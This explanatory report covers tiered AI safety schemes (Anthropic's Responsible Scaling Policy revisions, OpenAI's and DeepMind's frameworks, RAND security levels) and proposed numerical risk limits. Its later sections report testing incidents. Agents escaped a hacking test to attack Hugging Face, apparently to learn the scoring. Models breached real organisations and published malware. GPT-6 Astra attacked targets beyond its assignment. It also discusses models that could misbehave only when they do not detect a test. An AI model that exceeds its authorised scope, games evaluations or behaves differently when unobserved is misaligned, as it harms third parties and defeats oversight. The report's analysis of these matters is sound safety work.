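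The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria makes exact conformance part of the standard, but its fifth part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), keeps the seven EALs as ready-made packages of requirements. European authorities still use them for chips. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* shows a German certificate from 2025 that certifies an Infineon chip at EAL 6 until July 2030. A 2024 regulation created the European Union's own scheme, which adds two broader levels, "substantial" and "high", based on how capable an attacker the evaluators considered.

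Neither profiles nor levels solve the problem of updates. A certificate covers one exact version, so an administrator who installs a security patch may no longer be running the certified version, and one who doesn't is running software with a known flaw. Vendors can have small changes approved without a full evaluation, but this may be slow. Janovsky and colleagues found one such update that came three years after certification and fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified. Some vendors now release software continuously and may never have a stable version to certify. Patel expects the same difficulty with cloud services and products that contain AI.

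## How have AI companies used tiered safety levels?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind soon wrote their own tiered schemes. Anthropic has since revised its policy eight times and no longer uses ASLs to plan for future models.

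### From microbes to models

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health publish the American guidelines, which have four biosafety levels (BSLs).

| Level | Typical microbe | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary bench work and handwashing |
| BSL-2 | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets |
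| BSL-3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Safety cabinets for all open work, self-closing double doors, air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated zone |

A laboratory must have BSL-4 facilities before it brings in Ebola virus. Its staff usually know which microbe they have, and past infections have shown how it spreads and how often it kills. An AI developer has no such record for a new model, so it must run tests to find out what the model can do.

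In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the language models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could act autonomously to a limited degree or would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with textbooks and search engines. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

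Each level had a capability threshold, tests to show whether a model was near it, and a list of safeguards the model would then need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, if the safeguards were missing, Anthropic was supposed to pause development and deployment until it had them.

A model might cross a threshold between two tests. Anthropic therefore planned to test at least every three months, and at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The tests also had to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase short of the threshold. A model that narrowly avoided the warning would have one-sixth of the effective compute needed to cross, so at the next test it would have:

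4 × 1/6 ≈ 0.67 of the amount needed

Anthropic would then get its warning in time, provided that the tests could recognise a model that was still a factor of six away.

### The first revisions

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it broke the letter of its policy in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some testers left out basic techniques that improve a model's answers, such as asking it to reason step by step, so the model may have been more capable than it appeared. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, but the calculation above gives no protection without the buffer.

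Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, dropped the fixed buffer and lengthened the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic would now make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests chosen in advance. "ASL" now referred to a set of safeguards rather than a kind of model, so Anthropic could apply stricter safeguards to one dangerous ability without applying them to everything the model did.

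Anthropic also decided that one of its original thresholds had been too low. That threshold required ASL-3 safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive without human help. Under version 2.0, reaching that point only led to more testing and faster preparation. A new threshold covered models that could significantly speed up AI research.

In March 2025, with version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't naturally develop together. A model might be close to helping with weapons but far from automating research, and a single "ASL-4" would have to cover both. This is a reasonable objection to a single scale, but the change also removed the only deadline for working out the next safeguards.

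### What ASL-3 changed

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It used these stricter safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic had described its plans for these safeguards in October 2024. Access controls determine which customers can use the model with fewer restrictions. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, check requests and answers in real time. Other models examine conversations afterwards, and staff respond quickly when someone finds a "jailbreak", a way round the restrictions. To protect a model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy it, Anthropic planned to require several people's approval for access and to plant fake weights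 that would expose an intruder.

Anthropic narrowed the security standard in version 2.2, eight days before the release. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This is plausible if the thief keeps the weights, but a thief who published them would give everybody an unguarded model. The change also came when Anthropic was about to be held to the standard for the first time.

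Even so, ASL-3 is the best evidence that a tier can lead a company to build safeguards. Anthropic had to build them by a particular point or hold back a product, and it considers this pressure one of the policy's successes. It has also kept improving them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it met a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. A month earlier, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported that the company had blocked multiple accounts, which shows that its monitoring catches some people but not how many it misses.

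### Version 3.0 and the end of the unconditional pledge

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that would keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this commitment with two lists, one of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and one of measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low. Anthropic does not promise to follow the second list unilaterally.

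The current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the reason. The risk to society depends on every developer, so if Anthropic stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic could also no longer do safety research on the best models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules.

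Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but they depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
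| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If a close competitor is careless, neither of the first two promises applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but the policy does not require it to pause in this one.

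Version 3.0 also reduced the role of ASLs. Anthropic still uses them for the safeguards on its current models, but it found a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". Under the new version, a developer should instead make a strong argument about the remaining risk. For example, once a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, the developer would have to argue that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to get past its safeguards or steal the model. The American Common Criteria scheme also dropped its levels, but it replaced them with more prescriptive tests.

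Anthropic now publishes its own arguments in Risk Reports every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its section on misaligned models, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the argument is good enough. A report must have an outside review if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Anthropic concedes in the policy that different companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge them all.

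### Whether the changes broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for version 3.0, thought the earlier strategy of specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred public goals. The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on those commitments, so withdrawing them makes it harder for anyone to trust the next set or to negotiate a slowdown between companies. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance.

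Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force, since a pause by one company might reduce the total risk very little. But if every company uses the same argument, none of them will pause. A commitment that holds only when competitors are safe or far behind gives those competitors little reason to slow down first.

In a second post, thezvi called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because it relies on "strong arguments" that Anthropic judges for itself, and Anthropic can change the policy at any time. He thought Anthropic should at least follow its own recommendations for the industry while it was ahead. The first promise in the table comes close to this, but it applies only if Anthropic concludes that it has a highly capable model and a clear lead.

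Both sides agree that the policy was influential. GovAI reports that frameworks like it became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Law could in principle supply the outside enforcement that the policy lacks. However, thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. He worries that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and use another to make decisions.

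### The levels at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and RAND

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Each model gets separate ratings for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

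Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines Critical Capability Levels. Each describes an ability in one domain that could cause severe harm if the developer did nothing to prevent it. Testers look for early signs that a model is approaching a level, and DeepMind prepares a response if they find any.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security against theft by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 stops ordinary operations by the most capable states, and SL5 stops their top-priority operations.

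| Scheme | What a level describes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASLs | The safeguards on a present model |
| OpenAI's High and Critical | The harm a model could make possible |
| DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels | A dangerous ability in one domain |
| RAND's SL1 to SL5 | The attacker that security should withstand |

These levels are therefore not interchangeable. For example, RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, while ASL-3 in version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders. The companies do use RAND's levels to describe how much security a dangerous model needs. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could help design new biological weapons or automate AI research, but only in its list of recommendations for the whole industry. The February 2025 edition of DeepMind's framework recommended about SL2 for its cyber levels and SL4 for fully automated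 AI research.

OpenAI and DeepMind made their safeguards depend on other companies before Anthropic did. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI announced the change and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. DeepMind presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, which would work fully only if all the relevant companies adopted them.

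*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. The scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0, and they measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do.

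### GPT-6 Astra reaches the top level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattacks. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI was to stop developing such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and two days later the company began releasing the model to selected customers, with ordinary subscribers to follow. The public version refuses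 advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

The top level led to a partial pause of less than four weeks, tighter internal controls and a restricted product. Whether this was enough depends on how well the restrictions hold, since the underlying model still has the dangerous abilities. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay came from the rating, because OpenAI paused some other training during the same weeks, after its agents attacked a real company.

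Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a simulated environment, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The Critical level concerns what a model is able to do, while these results also depended on whether the model stayed within its instructions.

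OpenAI later responded more strongly to that second danger. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had put Astra on sale even though it had reached the top level for cyberattacks.

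### Models that reached outside their tests

The attack on a real company happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. The agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that the incident caused little tangible damage, but that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considered it a warning of what more capable systems could do.

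In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents exposed a gap in schemes that apply most safeguards when a model is released. The tests are supposed to determine which level a model belongs to, but a sufficiently capable model can do harm during the test. Microbiologists avoid this problem by examining an unidentified sample under precautions suited to what it might contain. An AI developer could similarly test every new model as if it already belonged to the level above, which would mean stronger barriers between the test and the internet.

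Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover models used inside a company. For models that could carry out sabotage, they include monitoring, restrictions on access, and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive people. Amodei has since asked lawmakers to require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model and again when it starts using the model internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

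### The research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to measure. It matters because AI that speeds up AI research could lead a company to reach all the other thresholds sooner than it expects. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of this threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research. But it said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Although it had determined that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

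Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the difference. The faster rate must also be at least twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly.

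Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow by a factor of:

9 × 9 = 81

Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily meet Anthropic's threshold. AI that only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, keeping progress constant when it would otherwise have halved, would not meet it either, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement. Anthropic clarified this in July 2026, the third time in six months that it had defined or redefined the threshold, and acknowledged that the idea was hard to measure.

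The next measurements were very close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

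The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's own estimate that the rate since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data could not show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors, in a filing before its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy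 pages. Anthropic had kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's published assessment, so outsiders could not check the basis for its decision.

Deciding early is sensible because progress can be measured only after the research that produced it. But it complicates the policy's commitments. Several apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had not concluded this about Mythos 5.2. The promise to delay also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but only if no competitor is close behind.

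Anthropic's plan for a company at the threshold includes ambitious security research, more thorough alignment testing, and logs of all critical AI development for other AI systems to search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold. Version 3.4 of its policy was still current on 12 November. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering another update, to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models.

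### A voluntary slowdown

Anthropic then slowed down in ways that the policy did not specifically require. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, or later if its safety work was not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety rather than to any incident. Anthropic had also recently paused general releases of new frontier models and used the extra time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

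Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research to improve future models. This gives staff time to examine the model first. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days plainly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that once AI began improving itself, it would need six more generations to reach the most dangerous abilities. The waits would then total only 84 days. Two weeks is also very little time to discover whether a model is hiding something. Anthropic does, however, describe the wait as an experiment and may lengthen it.

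Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. According to thezvi, Amodei has not explained why he thinks AI can be built safely or how Anthropic would find out if he was wrong.

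## What numerical risk target could AI be held to?

AI companies' tiers specify which abilities call for stronger safeguards, but they don't set a limit on how likely a catastrophe can be once those safeguards are in place. Several researchers have proposed adding a numerical safety target. For a catastrophe that could kill everyone, the proposed limits range from 1 in 100,000 to less than one in a million billion.

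### The proposals

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a company already accepts some risk whenever it releases a powerful model. For example, it might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. They want companies to state in advance how much risk they will accept, partly because a company that sees an estimate first can easily decide that the risk was acceptable all along. A limit on risk also leaves a company free to replace its safeguards when better ones appear.

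The main drawback of risk limits is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, and a company that needs a low estimate has an incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. They do not propose a number, but they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set one, after deciding how to weigh benefits, the cost of precautions and uncertainty.

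*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of risk and require developers to show that they meet it. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democracy, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. The paper doesn't give a unit of time or specify whether the limits cover a single model or everything a developer does. If 1 in 100,000 applied to each model and companies released 50 models a year, the total risk could reach 1 in 2,000 a year. The paper also quotes Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe. That is at least 10,000 times the paper's limit for loss of control, although his estimate covers the whole industry.

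In a third proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) include a unit of time. They ask developers to state a "risk tolerance" as probability multiplied by severity, per year. If severity is hard to quantify, developers could instead limit the probability of a described event. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure only illustrates the format, and it is lenient, since a 10% yearly chance compounds to about 65% over ten years.

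The developer would then translate the tolerance into measurable levels of the model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards' effectiveness. A more capable model needs better safeguards to stay within the same tolerance. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the most serious harms, so a developer may be able to meet its tolerance only by limiting the model's abilities.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price bases his number on aviation, assuming about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. He offers this as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. Price does not say what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. It could be one model, one year or the whole development of AI. The choice matters less for his main purpose,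 which was to show that even a small chance of such a disaster deserves attention.

### Kent's scaling argument

A plane crash kills a few hundred people at most, so a limit for human extinction should presumably be much lower than one for flights. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, tried to work out how much lower. He was writing about a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people had worried that it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. One group of physicists calculated that the chance over the collider's ten-year life was below 2×10⁻⁸, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied it by the world population of the time:

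2×10⁻⁸ × 6×10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

He argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the physicists' panel called the multiplication behind that figure "absurd".

Kent then looked for an existing standard. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 10⁻⁶ a year for the people most exposed. Kent took this as a limit on accidents that kill about five people, and scaled it to the whole population:

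10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6×10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

If future lives count as much as present ones, the limit is even stricter. Suppose 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years. Extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times the number of people alive now, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²² a year.

Kent also discusses two less strict figures. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying life on Earth had been above three in a million. Kent found no calculation that could have produced such a number. Some people involved in collider policy suggested an "asteroid test", which accepts a man-made extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year.

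The table compares these limits by the expected number of deaths, assuming the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today.

| Source of the limit | Highest permitted risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, for loss of control | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Compton, for the bomb tests | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| Price | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ per year | 8 per year |
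| Kent, counting people alive now | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | 0.000008 per year |

The result does not depend on nuclear waste in particular. Scaling Price's figure of one accident in 10 million flights in the same way, assuming a crash kills 150 people, gives about 2×10⁻¹⁵ per flight.

The argument depends on treating the old limit as a limit on expected deaths, but the Board was limiting each individual's risk. Its limit was the same whether a site endangered five people or three hundred. If Kent had assumed 300 deaths instead of five, he would have got a limit of 5×10⁻¹⁴. Read literally, the Board's limit would even permit a 10⁻⁶ yearly risk of extinction, since each person's risk would be no higher than that allowed for someone near a waste site. Hardly anyone would accept this, because it ignores how many people would die together. Kent thought proportional scaling was, if anything, too lenient,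 since societies usually pay extra to avoid very large losses.

A second weakness is Kent's choice of standard. The Thames Barrier's limit was a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a flood over the top. If such a flood would kill 1,000 people, Kent's method would have set the limit at 5×10⁻⁹ a year, which is 200,000 times stricter. Part of the difference is reasonable, because the barrier reduces a natural danger while a waste site creates a new one. But existing policies are too inconsistent to yield a single number, and Kent picked one of the stricter policies.

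Finally, the calculation leaves out benefits. Kent partly accepted this criticism, agreeing that a full cost-benefit analysis might show 10⁻¹⁵ to be too strict. But he replied that the argument about 120 deaths already allows for benefits, because people would reject the collider over that many deaths despite knowing what physicists hoped to learn from it.

### The case for accepting more risk

AI's potential benefits are much larger than a collider's. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented 1% of those deaths through better medicine, it would save 600,000 lives a year. Counting only people alive now, that would balance a yearly extinction risk of:

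600,000 ÷ (8×10⁹) ≈ 7.5×10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 13,000

This is 75 billion times Kent's limit. Someone who also counts the 10¹⁷ future lives would get 6×10⁻¹², unless the medical advances benefited future generations too.

Not building AI also has risks. Kent conceded that science might make a discovery that saves many future lives. If AI helped astronomers deflect asteroids and cut the extinction risk from them by a tenth, it would remove a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ a year, which is 100,000 times what Kent would let AI add. The same reasoning applies to pandemics and wars, and to the danger that a less careful developer builds the technology first. A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year on the risk AI adds, with no allowance for the risk it removes, could therefore leave humanity less safe.

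These arguments justify a higher limit on risk, but not unlimited risk. Waiting might make AI safer while only postponing its benefits. In the medical example, a year's delay leads to 600,000 deaths, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 13,000. Someone who thinks the chance is several per cent, and that another year of safety work would remove even a hundredth of it, should prefer to wait. The argument about careless rivals also depends on what they would do, and each developer has an interest in assuming the worst of the others.

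A numerical target also raises a question of consent. Kent rejected the asteroid test because an unavoidable natural risk does not usually entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on other people. He wrote that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. Even if a risk were worth taking, ALARP would require reducing it as far as reasonably practicable.

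Opponents of very low limits also say that such limits would stop almost every human activity, because someone can always imagine a tiny chance of disaster. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". Kent thought it premature to give up on strict limits before anyone had tried to meet them. Price accepted that the worry was reasonable in general but thought it irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". An estimate of 10% is at least 10,000 times every limit in the table, so people who hold such estimates can reject the present risk without deciding which limit is right.

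### Whether a developer could show compliance

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 test episodes, each a complete task, and sees no dangerous failure. By the formula for failure-free running, the developer can be 95% confident that the model fails in at most 3×10⁻⁴ of episodes. If customers run a million episodes a day, that still allows:

3×10⁻⁴ × 1,000,000 = 300 failures per day

The developer would need 3 million failure-free episodes to show that failures will occur less than once a day, and about 1.1 billion to show that they will occur less than once a year.

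Most of these failures would not cause a catastrophe. But 300 failures a day is about 110,000 a year, so to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000, no more than one failure in 11 billion could lead to one. Ordinary tests cannot measure that proportion. Supporting Kent's limit by testing for catastrophes directly would take 3×10¹⁵ years of operation without one, roughly 200,000 times the age of the universe.

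Even the figure of 300 holds only if customers' tasks resemble the tests. Customers will find new uses for the model, and some will try to break its safeguards. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise a test. A model that misbehaved only when it did not detect a test could pass all 10,000 episodes and then fail far more than 300 times a day. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, likewise doubt that laboratory behaviour can establish how AI systems will act elsewhere or interact with people and one another.

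The collider physicists had better evidence than any AI developer has. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, producing collisions like those in the collider, without destroying it. A second group of physicists used the Moon's survival to calculate limits on the risk over ten years, which ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 2×10⁻¹¹ depending on their assumptions about how strangelets would form and behave. Even the lowest limit, expressed per year, is about 2,000 times Kent's. The physicists relied mainly on theory, which gave them strong reasons to think that killer strangelets do not exist.

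AI has neither a natural experiment of this kind nor a comparable theory. Wasil and colleagues suggest that developers could look for evidence in a model's internal workings. One test would be to train some models to behave well for deceptive reasons, mix them with honest models that give identical answers, and see whether researchers can identify the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on models' internal workings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A year later, Touzet and colleagues still described the results of such research as limited.

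### How AI risk models produce a number

If testing cannot establish the risk, an analyst can try to calculate it from its parts, as engineers do in a probabilistic risk assessment. Touzet and colleagues divide this work into building scenarios, which trace each step from a dangerous ability to harm, and estimating how likely and how harmful each scenario is.

For a cyberattack, the analyst might multiply four factors. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 30 and the success rate to 8%, the loss becomes:

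100 × 30 × 0.08 × $1 million = $240 million

AI would then be responsible for an extra $140 million. The calculation is simple, but it multiplies the errors in its four factors. If each factor could be three times too low, the total could be 81 times too low.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models of this kind, for attacks ranging from phishing to espionage by states. They had to estimate how much an AI model with a given score on hacking tests would help an attacker. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine of the 43 security experts they approached provided estimates. Each expert gave a best guess and a range for every factor, discussed the answers with the others, and then estimated again. They then drew values from these ranges many times by computer to produce a range for the total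 loss. One scenario could require up to 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other scenarios they had a language model play five different experts.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected loss. In the other two they decreased it, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the language model giving narrower ranges than the original data supported. For the same scenario, people's estimate of the increase could be more than ten times the language model's. Some of the human answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

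More recently, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) attempted to compare an AI model's estimated harm directly with a limit in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in six out of ten attempts, would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it online. They compared this with a reference figure of $1 billion.

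The uncertainty about the $500 billion alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. The researchers assumed values for most of the other inputs and did not calculate a range for the combined uncertainty. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help. About $50 billion of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes, where defenders already use AI a lot. If AI helped them prevent three-quarters of that extra harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. All these figures are above the reference, but the comparison is loose because the reference comes from laws that define a catastrophe by the damage from a single incident, whereas most of the modelled harm is the sum of many small crimes.

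Evidence about AI capabilities is also limited. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed the simulated attack twice in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate expected harm. Stages such as producing and spreading an agent depend on materials and practical laboratory skill, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with these stages.

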